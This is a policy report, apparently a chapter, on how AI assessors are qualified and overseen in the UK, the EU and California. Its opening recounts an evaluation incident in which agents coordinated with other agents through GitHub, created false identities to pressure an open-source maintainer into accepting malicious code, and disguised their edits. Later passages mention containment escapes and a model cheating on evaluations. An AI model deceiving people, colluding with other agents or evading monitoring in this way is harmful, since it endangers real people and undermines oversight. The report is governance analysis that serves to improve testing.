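In July 2026 UK AISI was comparing one of its existing simulated networks with a new one. It did 122 runs across seven models, with the developers' cyber filters off, and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions.

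Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind.

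In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

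UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve without going outside the exercise. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. UK AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought this necessary.

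UK AISI had no system designed to monitor the runs in real time. On 28 July a general security monitor flagged traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It then tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring that can block an action, and began designing tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, had helped with the work. In *Control ownership perspective*, Ciaran Martin, the agency's first head, praised the speed of the changes and urged other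 testers to follow AISI's example. On 23 October, AISI (2026) published a further inquiry into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

UK AISI found the problem itself, published an account of it, chose the remedies and decided when to resume. It also said it planned an independent review by METR, but nobody outside the institute had been responsible for checking its containment beforehand. An accreditor that asked who was monitoring the runs live would probably have found the gap before July.

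### The assurance roadmap of September 2025

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the government's plan for private testers in its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*. "Assurance" here covers both checking a recruitment tool for bias and testing whether a frontier model will help with pathogens. Research for the department in 2024 had counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in Britain, but their customers had no reliable way to tell good work from bad.

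The department considered three ways to fix this:

- It could support certification or registration of individual professionals, with a body checking each assessor's skills and holding them to a code of ethics.
- It could support certification of processes, with a body checking that a particular method of assessment meets a standard.
- It could have assurance firms accredited, with UKAS, the national accreditor, examining each firm as it examines laboratories and inspection bodies.

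It preferred to start with individual professionals because certifying a process or accrediting a firm requires a settled standard for the work, and standards for AI assurance were still immature. A profession can agree on the skills and conduct it expects from its members while its methods are still changing.

Certification was a later goal. The department planned first to bring together a consortium of professional bodies, standards organisations and others to write a voluntary code of ethics. The consortium would then work on a skills framework and on what information assessors need from the companies they assess. The department also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, which it planned to open to applicants in spring 2026.

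This order makes sense for a young field, and a personal certificate would be useful where a few specialists move between employers. But relying on it would be risky, because qualified auditors in the Gujarat trial still reported false readings when the plants chose and paid them. A code of ethics would give a certified AI assessor a reason to resist a client's pressure, but the client could still hire a more lenient assessor next time.

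UK AISI's July incident also shows what certifying individuals would miss. Its staff were clearly skilled, but the failures were in the network controls, the monitoring and an old decision about internet access that nobody had revisited in time. These are the organisation's responsibility, and accrediting firms would cover them.

Some of the missing standards may eventually come from UK AISI. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026), AISI offered to work with developers and others on practices that could later inform formal technical standards, and said it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. The proposal covers how developers build and control their models, so it would give assessors something to check companies against but would not determine who is qualified to be an assessor.

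### Washington asks for the first look

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model for testing, although similar American organisations had. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays that report, says this was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of pre-release testing. British officials worried that American developers were becoming more protectionist.

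Later that month Politico reported a possible reason. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. Many later stories repeated Politico's, including Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which came through Reuters. Politico's two unnamed sources were a person who knew about the matter and a senior US official, according to a Greek account, Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official then confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The evidence for the request is therefore fairly good, because an official from each government confirmed it, though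 none of the sources spoke on the record.

It is less certain that the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. The company declined to comment on Politico's report, and said only that the model was available to some US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but the other reports name only Mythos 5.1.

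The American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared a new model with partners, and that it applied this policy to every new frontier model. This concern is reasonable when a model can find unknown flaws in software. The policy had not completely excluded UK AISI. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

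Even a short wait could matter, though. If UK AISI had to wait for US agencies to use the 30 days that the June executive order allows them, it might have only a few days to test the model, or might get it after the developer had decided to release it.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (Rozen) notes that spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that UK AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the Telegraph attributed the reversal to Narayan's lobbying. Narayan attributed it to a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers could talk to technology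 executives.

NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when he was asked how long the arrangement would last, he said "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when relying on another country's technology. He had reason to be careful, because in June the United States had temporarily stopped foreign users from getting two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

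UK AISI is a valuable partner for developers, and its record probably helped ministers make their case. But its skill and budget could not get it a model that a foreign government wanted to withhold. A British law might not have helped either. Parliament could require testing before a company sells a model in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Private assessors certified under the roadmap would face the same obstacle, because certification could assure a developer of their competence without obliging the developer or its government to provide the model.

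## The EU: accredited bodies for AI products, external evaluators for frontier models

The EU has a system for qualifying some AI testers before they start work, but it does not cover testers of frontier models. Under the AI Act, in force since August 2024, national governments designate private organisations, called notified bodies, to examine certain AI products before sale. Developers of frontier models choose their own outside evaluators under a voluntary code. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate those models itself.

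Once the relevant rules apply, a company may need a notified body's certificate before it can sell software that picks wanted people out of a crowd on station cameras. The developer of Heron, the imaginary model from the earlier sections, will not need one, even if Heron could help someone grow a pathogen.

### Which products need a notified body

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is used in one of eight listed areas, such as hiring, education or biometrics, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. In seven of the eight areas, the provider checks its own system without an outside assessor (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*). All four authors work for Germany's national accreditation body but write in their own names.

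Biometric systems are the exception. A provider may check its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that put the law's requirements into engineering terms, or equivalent common specifications. If neither exists, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body. Demand for notified bodies could therefore fall once the standards arrive.

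The existing law for each product governs the AI inside it, as with medical devices and machinery. The AI counts as high-risk only if that law already requires an outside check. Jacobs and colleagues object that this classification leaves out the dangers that AI itself adds.

### From accreditation to designation

The European Commission's *Article 31*, as amended in July 2026, requires a notified body to be independent of the provider it assesses, that provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy that could compromise their judgement.

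A notified body needs its own technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant kinds of AI and data. It may subcontract only if it has enough in-house expertise to judge the subcontractor's work. Its staff must keep what they learn secret, except from the national authorities that oversee them or where the law requires disclosure.

It must also carry liability insurance, unless its government takes on the liability. An insurer has a reason to care whether the body works carefully, as the fire insurers did with Underwriters Laboratories.

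A body normally starts with its country's national accreditor, which assesses it and then monitors it. It then applies to its government's notifying authority. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 30 Notification Procedure*, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, specifies which activities and types of AI system the body will cover, and encloses evidence of the body's competence. A government can send other evidence instead of accreditation. As passed in 2024, the Act gave the Commission and the other states two weeks to object to an accredited body and two months to object to one without accreditation. Under Article 37 of the *EU AI Act*, the Commission must investigate whenever there is reason to doubt a notified body's competence.

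On 14 October 2026, the British Standards Institution (BSI) announced an assessment service for high-risk biometric systems, including remote identification and emotion recognition. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that BSI is running the service as a pilot while it seeks designation as a notified body. Following the Act's procedure, BSI reviews the provider's technical documents, quality management and, where relevant, model and data. But until a member state designates BSI, the service can only help a company prepare for the legal check. A notified body must be established in a member state, so a British organisation would normally need a subsidiary there.

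DEKRA, a competitor, announced in March that the Dutch accreditor had accredited it for the same kinds of system. DEKRA has not announced a designation either.

BSI launched two other schemes the same day. One tests finished language-model applications, such as chatbots, for correct answers, factual consistency and toxic language. The other checks how a company manages the risks of a particular AI product. Both are voluntary, so a buyer who sees a BSI certificate has to ask what BSI assessed and whether any regulator recognises the result.

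The camera company has time to wait for a designated body because in June the EU postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products. In *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, Pala (2026) attributes the delay to concerns that neither companies nor regulators were ready.

### What the Code of Practice requires of developers

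The Act calls the most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". As passed, it presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold for a frontier model. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet these requirements. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign any part of the code.

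An early draft named the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, as a possible tester before release. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes the promise of "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". In the final version, the developer is responsible for finding the evaluator.

Under the safety and security chapter, a developer must have independent external evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. They count as independent if the developer doesn't control them through money, management or operations. They don't need accreditation, and the chapter has no equivalent of the insurance rule for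 notified bodies.

The access provisions are generous as written. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the model's written reasoning, output probabilities and internal activity, as well as the version with the fewest safeguards. That would give Heron's evaluator much more than the black-box access most outside testers get. But developers only have to give "adequate" access, so they can argue that a particular test needs less. Evaluators must also get enough time, normally at least 20 business days. The developer may not store or analyse an evaluator's test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train the next model on the questions.

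The first of two exceptions covers a model that is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that the comparison rests partly on benchmark scores. If Heron 2 matched Heron's scores in biology and resembled it in other ways, the developer could skip outside biology tests. This saves effort on minor updates, but METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that scores can establish little when a model cheats.

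The second exception applies if the developer looks early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but can't appoint one. The developer must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. With so few testing groups, some developers may legitimately need this exception. But developers could also claim it if evaluators turn them down for offering too little time or wanting too much control over publication.

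After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model for research. They may not retaliate against evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators don't, for example, deliberately disrupt the service or misuse personal data. This gives evaluators some of the legal protection they asked for in their September letter.

The duties of a company that hasn't signed are less clear. In an interview reported by ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, describes using external experts for very capable models as an obligation under the Act itself. But Article 55, which sets the duties for these models, requires developers to evaluate them and to assess and reduce their risks, without expressly requiring outside evaluators. A company like Meta could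 argue that strong internal testing is enough, and the Commission would have to show that it isn't.

### Scoring the evaluators

The AI Office has begun to define "qualified" more precisely. On 15 July 2026 it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations, and in October it published a report on the discussion. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Participants suggested criteria for judging financial and managerial independence, among other changes. The AI Office says its views may change as the field develops.

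The AI Office chose participants partly for their experience evaluating these models, so some may have been helping to write the criteria for their own work. It could hardly have avoided this, since few other people know how to do it.

Scoring falls between registration and accreditation. The AI Office would use the scores in judging whether a developer had complied with the Act, so hiring a weak evaluator could count against the developer. Nothing published so far suggests that an evaluator would need a minimum score before starting work. The AI Office also has a Network of Evaluators, but people joined it by attending one of two workshops and agreeing to be included, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

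On 27 November the AI Office invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether there should be public tiers of qualification for these evaluators, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office could assign them. It also asks how to credit confidential work. This matters because an evaluator's most relevant experience may be a test that a developer never allowed it to publish.

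### The Commission's own evaluations

The Commission can have a model evaluated without relying on evaluators that the developer chooses. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from the developer. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, and it may appoint independent experts to do the work. A developer that obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model or take it off the EU market.

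| | Notified body | External evaluator under the Code | Expert appointed by the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester? | Provider, from the designated bodies | Developer | Commission |
| Who checks competence? | A national authority, usually after accreditation | Developer, subject to questions from the AI Office | Commission |
| When? | Before sale | During the developer's risk assessment, and again after release | When the Commission lacks information or suspects a systemic risk |
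| What can follow a bad result? | No certificate, so no legal sale | Developer decides whether the risk is acceptable | Commission can demand changes or restrict the model |

These powers matter because voluntary access had worked poorly. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cyber model in May 2026, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no agreement.

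So far the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives the 29th. In some of them, the Commission asked how developers of advanced models used independent external evaluators. Virkkunen told ECO in November that the companies had replied and the AI Office was studying their answers.

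The AI Office later sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the summer's incidents. It asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether anyone in the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. A scientific panel of independent experts, created under the Act to support enforcement, contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Virkkunen admitted that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press, and added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

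Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites Bloomberg's unnamed sources, who said the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had sent only requests for information.

The AI Office may not be ready to test many models itself. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, about a third of UK AISI's staff. In September the Commission was still building secure environments for testing advanced models (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). The Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser.

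Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wants the AI Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models, which would also be the sensible way to use a small team.

The Commission's powers are also weakest before release. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules while a model was being tested, but that the Act would apply if the model escaped and affected the EU market, as he said had happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, so a developer might challenge even that reading in court. Either way, the Commission probably could not demand to examine Heron in the weeks before launch, when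 its findings could be most useful. And if the developer never offered Heron in Europe, as Anthropic initially did with Mythos 5.1, the Commission would have little power over the developer.

### Could notified bodies test frontier models?

The EU could amend the Act so that Heron needed a notified body's certificate before sale. An authority would then check the evaluator before it started work, and the developer could no longer release Heron without an evaluator just because it had failed to find one. The ban on conflicting consultancy would also rule out arrangements like Goodfire's at OpenAI, where the assessor helps to debug the training it might later have to judge.

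Missing standards make assessment harder but don't always prevent it. For biometric systems, the Act requires providers to use a notified body when harmonised standards are missing, and the body has to work from the Act's own requirements. Someone could argue that Heron's assessor should do the same.

The requirements for frontier models, however, are much less definite. The Act specifies what the camera company's documentation, data and accuracy controls must cover, but it requires Heron's developer to assess and reduce systemic risk, and under the Code the developer sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. A notified body could check Heron against those criteria, which would be close to a compliance audit. If it decided instead that the criteria were too lax, the notified body, a private company, would be setting the level of danger that Europeans have to accept.

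Different assessors would also reach different answers. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, argues that evaluations need specifications clear enough for a regulator in one country to interpret results from an evaluator in another. Without such specifications, a developer could look across member states for the notified body with the easiest tests, much as issuers of mortgage securities shopped for ratings.

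It is also unclear who would do the work. BSI and DEKRA know how to assess management systems and documents, but BSI's new test for language models checks for wrong answers and toxic text, not for help with pathogens or cyberattacks. METR and SecureBio have more relevant skills but are American, so they would need European subsidiaries as well as the insurance and permanent staff that Article 31 requires. The EU has already had to postpone its high-risk rules by 16 months because companies and regulators weren't ready. If it made a certificate compulsory for frontier models before anyone could issue one, it would have to block every new model or postpone that rule too.

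Designation would also leave the payment problem unsolved, as certification did in Gujarat. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to the companies they assess.

For now, extending the notified-body system to frontier models would probably lead to certificates that give more assurance than the testing can support. The EU could get much of the benefit by applying the conditions for notified bodies to external evaluators. The AI Office could give low scores to evaluators that sell consultancy to the developer or have no liability insurance, and refuse to treat their work as independent evidence. It could also appoint evaluators itself under Article 92, so that the developer doesn't choose them, though usually only after a model's release.

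## California: registered auditors and designated verification organisations

The EU's notified bodies check products against requirements that legislators have already written. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed giving private bodies a larger role in a system they call "regulatory markets". The government decides which outcomes it wants, such as an upper limit on some kind of accident, and licenses private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Each company covered must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators compete on price and method, and can lose their licences if they miss the government's targets.

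A private regulator could change its tests faster than a legislature can change a law, and it could profit from inventing a better method. But companies might choose whichever regulator was easiest to satisfy, so the scheme relies on the government to monitor the results. That could work for delivery drones, where officials can count crashes, but catastrophes caused by frontier models would be much rarer. Suppose a strict verifier's clients together have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient verifier's clients have a 1-in-100 chance. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years would be about 99% for the strict verifier's clients and 90% for the lenient one's, so the government probably couldn't tell the verifiers apart by their results. It would have to judge them by their methods, as an accreditor does.

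Fathom, a nonprofit, has promoted a version of this idea under the name independent verification organisations (IVOs). In 2026 Virginia chose to study the idea and Connecticut chose to pilot it. California passed a law, SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, according to an Assembly committee analysis.

### How SB 813 shrank

The first version of state senator Jerry McNerney's bill was much closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal than the final version. According to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have appointed private regulatory organisations for renewable three-year terms. Each would have needed a plan for containing specific dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that escape their developers' control. These organisations would have certified models and revoked the certificates of any that did not meet requirements.

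Certification would also have given developers a strong defence in court. If someone sued over an injury or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise.

Legislators replaced this plan with a state commission that would write standards for auditors. Amendments of 24 August 2026 then removed the commission and the state's duty to develop minimum and advanced safety standards. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the amendments. It thinks companies can develop AI responsibly through impact assessments and risk-management programmes, without the problems it associates with third-party audits.

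Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September, along with AB 1405, a bill by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, whereas Illinois has made audits compulsory for large developers.

### AB 1405: a register that works like a licence

From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. Mondaq explains that an applicant submits:

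- its name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of its services
- a standard operating procedure that refers to recognised standards, such as those of ISO and NIST.

This is ordinary registration in that auditors don't have to pass an examination, but it also works as a licence because they can't legally do the work without registering. Clients may therefore read more into a registration number than they should, especially as auditors must display it in their advertising.

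The California Chamber of Commerce raised this problem when it opposed an earlier version of the bill. Its representative, Laura Bennett, told legislators that the field had no objective standards for judging auditors and that a register without them would "promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to Citizen Portal. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, supported the bill as a first step and compared AI audits with the audited accounts that businesses already rely on. The final law sets rules for auditors' independence and reports, but Bennett's objection still applies to their competence.

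An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It may not evaluate its own earlier work, so a firm that designed the pathogen filters for Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, could not later audit them. It also may not assign anyone who had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. The former head of biosecurity at Heron's developer would have to wait a year before auditing the model's pathogen safeguards, but a former salesperson might not have to wait.

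These rules would probably cover some of the recent jobs and pending job offers that Bak-Coleman said AEF-1 missed. But the ban on interests that impair objectivity can hardly cover an auditor's hope of being hired again, because it would then rule out every auditor paid by its client.

Every report must state the audit's scope, objectives and limitations, give the results with supporting documents, and describe whether the client followed its own safety standards. It must also set out how to fix any faults and include a signed and dated statement of compliance. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. If Heron caused harm in 2034, investigators could consult a 2029 audit to see what the auditor had checked.

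The Government Operations Agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The law treats licensed accountants in good standing as meeting certain independence and reporting requirements, and leaves the state accountancy board to coordinate enforcement against them. This makes sense for checks on documents and controls, but an accounting licence is not evidence that someone can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge.

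Most of the testing described in earlier sections may fall outside the law. The law covers audits of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53, the frontier AI law that Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework, so a check on whether Heron's developer had followed its framework would probably count. A measurement of how much Heron helps someone grow a pathogen would probably count only if it was part of that check. The version of SB 813 in the California Assembly analysis also covered assessments made under an "advanced safety standard", but the final law does not. METR could probably keep measuring time horizons in California without registering.

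### SB 813: how an auditor becomes an IVO

SB 813 adds a voluntary designation above registration. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency may designate an auditor as an IVO if the auditor has demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing the measurements and methods for doing so. An applicant must submit its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and enough documentation for the agency to check its claims.

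The agency must write the detailed criteria. It must at least consider whether an applicant can assess risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from a developer at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. OpenAI says its payments to assessors already work this way.

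Designation is the closest thing to accreditation in California's scheme, but the statute leaves out several parts of the systems in other industries:

- **Scope.** NVLAP accredits a laboratory for named tests. SB 813 doesn't require a designation to name any, so a firm that had proved itself on hiring software could call itself an IVO when bidding to examine Heron.
- **Term.** OSHA's recognition of a laboratory lasts five years. The final version of SB 813 sets no expiry date.
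- **Proof of skill.** An applicant has to describe its methods, but the law doesn't require it to show that they work, for example by finding a dangerous ability that the agency has planted in a model.
- **Timing.** The criteria concern a system or model "in operation". This wording fits a chatbot already on sale better than a model still in training, though a developer that was using Heron internally might count as operating it.

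The agency could fill most of these gaps when it writes its criteria. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know what a serious test requires, but they will also help decide who is qualified to check their employers.

An IVO can lose its status for misrepresenting facts, failing to follow appropriate standards, having a conflict that impairs its independence, keeping poor records or letting its cybersecurity lapse. The agency must also consider conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. Under that provision, it might reasonably ask an assessor to explain a containment failure like Irregular's or UK AISI's. The law doesn't mention appeals, so the agency would have to provide for them in its procedures.

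Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, its funding and any changes to the information in its application, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any company. The legislature could therefore learn how an IVO tests for pathogen risks without learning that Heron had failed the test.

### What an audit is worth in court

Developers can refuse an audit, so the law relies on enough of them wanting one. SB 813 offers them a small advantage in lawsuits. If someone sues over harm that an AI system allegedly caused, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the meaning of this is unclear, but a court might treat the audit as a mitigating factor.

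The wording is odd in three ways. The advantage depends on using an identified standard, so an ordinary registered auditor's work might qualify, not only an IVO's. The law refers to an audit having taken place but doesn't say that the developer had to do well in it. The clause also has no effect until the agency identifies a standard, but legislators removed the state's duty to write any.

A relevant audit can also help the plaintiff. If an IVO warned that Heron's filters were weak and the developer released Heron anyway, the plaintiff's lawyer would want the jury to see that report. A developer might respond by fixing the filters, but it might instead ask for a narrower audit next time.

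Some invented figures illustrate how this could affect a developer's choice of auditor. Suppose Heron's developer faces a 2% chance each year of losing a $500 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $10 million. A thorough audit costs $2 million and a lenient one $300,000. If the jury can't tell them apart and either would cut the expected cost by 10%, the benefit is worth $1 million, which is more than the lenient audit costs but less than the thorough one.

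If the stronger protection in the first version of SB 813 had halved the expected cost, the thorough audit would have left the developer $3 million better off and the lenient one $4.7 million better off. Stronger protection would lead more developers to seek audits without giving them a reason to choose the more thorough auditor.

A thorough audit is better for the developer than a lenient one only if its quality affects the risk of disaster or the outcome in court. If it finds a fault and fixing that fault halves the chance of a disaster, the developer saves $5 million even without special protection in court. A good plaintiff's lawyer could also show that a lenient audit was worthless, which is easier under the final law's weak wording because the lawyer doesn't first have to overcome a presumption in the developer's favour.

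The advantage in court probably won't persuade many developers to accept an audit they would otherwise have refused, and those it does persuade will have some reason to look for an easy one. Careful developers have better reasons to hire a thorough auditor, such as finding dangerous faults before release. Whether lenient auditors do well will depend mostly on how strict the agency is in designating them. The Gujarat trial and the credit-rating failures are reasons to worry, because in both cases qualified firms gave flattering results to clients that chose and paid them.

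The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they chose. SB 813 regulates those assessors but lets the companies choose them.

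The first large case could come soon. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. No company had been audited under SB 813 by then, but the lawsuit gives developers a more concrete reason to ask how much such an audit might help them.

### The September order

On 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for IVOs, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives 1 December 2027 as the deadline for key work on the register of auditors.

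Newsom also asked whether California should go further. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists four ideas for officials and outside experts to study:

1. Developers of frontier models would have IVOs embedded on site to conduct regular audits and evaluations.
2. The safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that these companies already file would need independent verification.
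3. Each frontier model would have a "kill switch", an emergency shutdown that an IVO would test on an ongoing basis.
4. Companies would have to report more incidents in which they lost control of a model, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

Newsom had already rejected a version of the third idea. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that in 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully.

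Embedding assessors by law would differ from the arrangements that OpenAI and Anthropic made later that autumn. OpenAI told NPR that its assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance, but OpenAI would still decide whether to allow it. If a state gave an IVO the legal power to speak to employees, the company would need a legal reason to refuse.

*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists four experts who advised on the recommendations: Hadfield; Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under President Biden; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. Hadfield, an inventor of the idea, was therefore helping the state decide how far to take it. She understands it better than almost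 anyone, but the state would also have benefited from having a prominent sceptic of private regulators on the panel.

### Choices left open by SB 53

IVOs will have more to check if SB 53 produces detailed and reliable information. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 10 November 2026) examines the law's implementation. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and publish evidence about it, and gives public bodies some power to verify their claims. Ziosi and colleagues defend this as a way to act before the risks are well understood without locking in rules that may turn out to be wrong. Two of them may have an interest in the outcome, since Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has moved to Anthropic and Conrad Stosz works for Transluce.

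The early choices they identify include which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. All three would affect auditors. If the rules cover only a few companies, an IVO that loses one client could lose much of its income. If Heron's framework promises to block 99% of pathogen requests in a named test, an auditor can check whether it does, but a promise of "strong safeguards" gives the auditor little to check.

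Incident reports could also help the state judge its auditors. Catastrophes are too rare to distinguish strict IVOs from lenient ones, but lesser failures are already common. If an IVO approved Heron's containment and agents escaped a month later, the agency would have good reason to review the IVO's work. It would need to allow for the possibility that the company changed its systems after the audit, and that a company that reports honestly could look worse than one that hides its failures.

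SB 53 was never meant to be final in its present form, and Ziosi and colleagues also write that California will need a stronger evaluation system and a response to recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI fully automates AI research.

### The November recommendations

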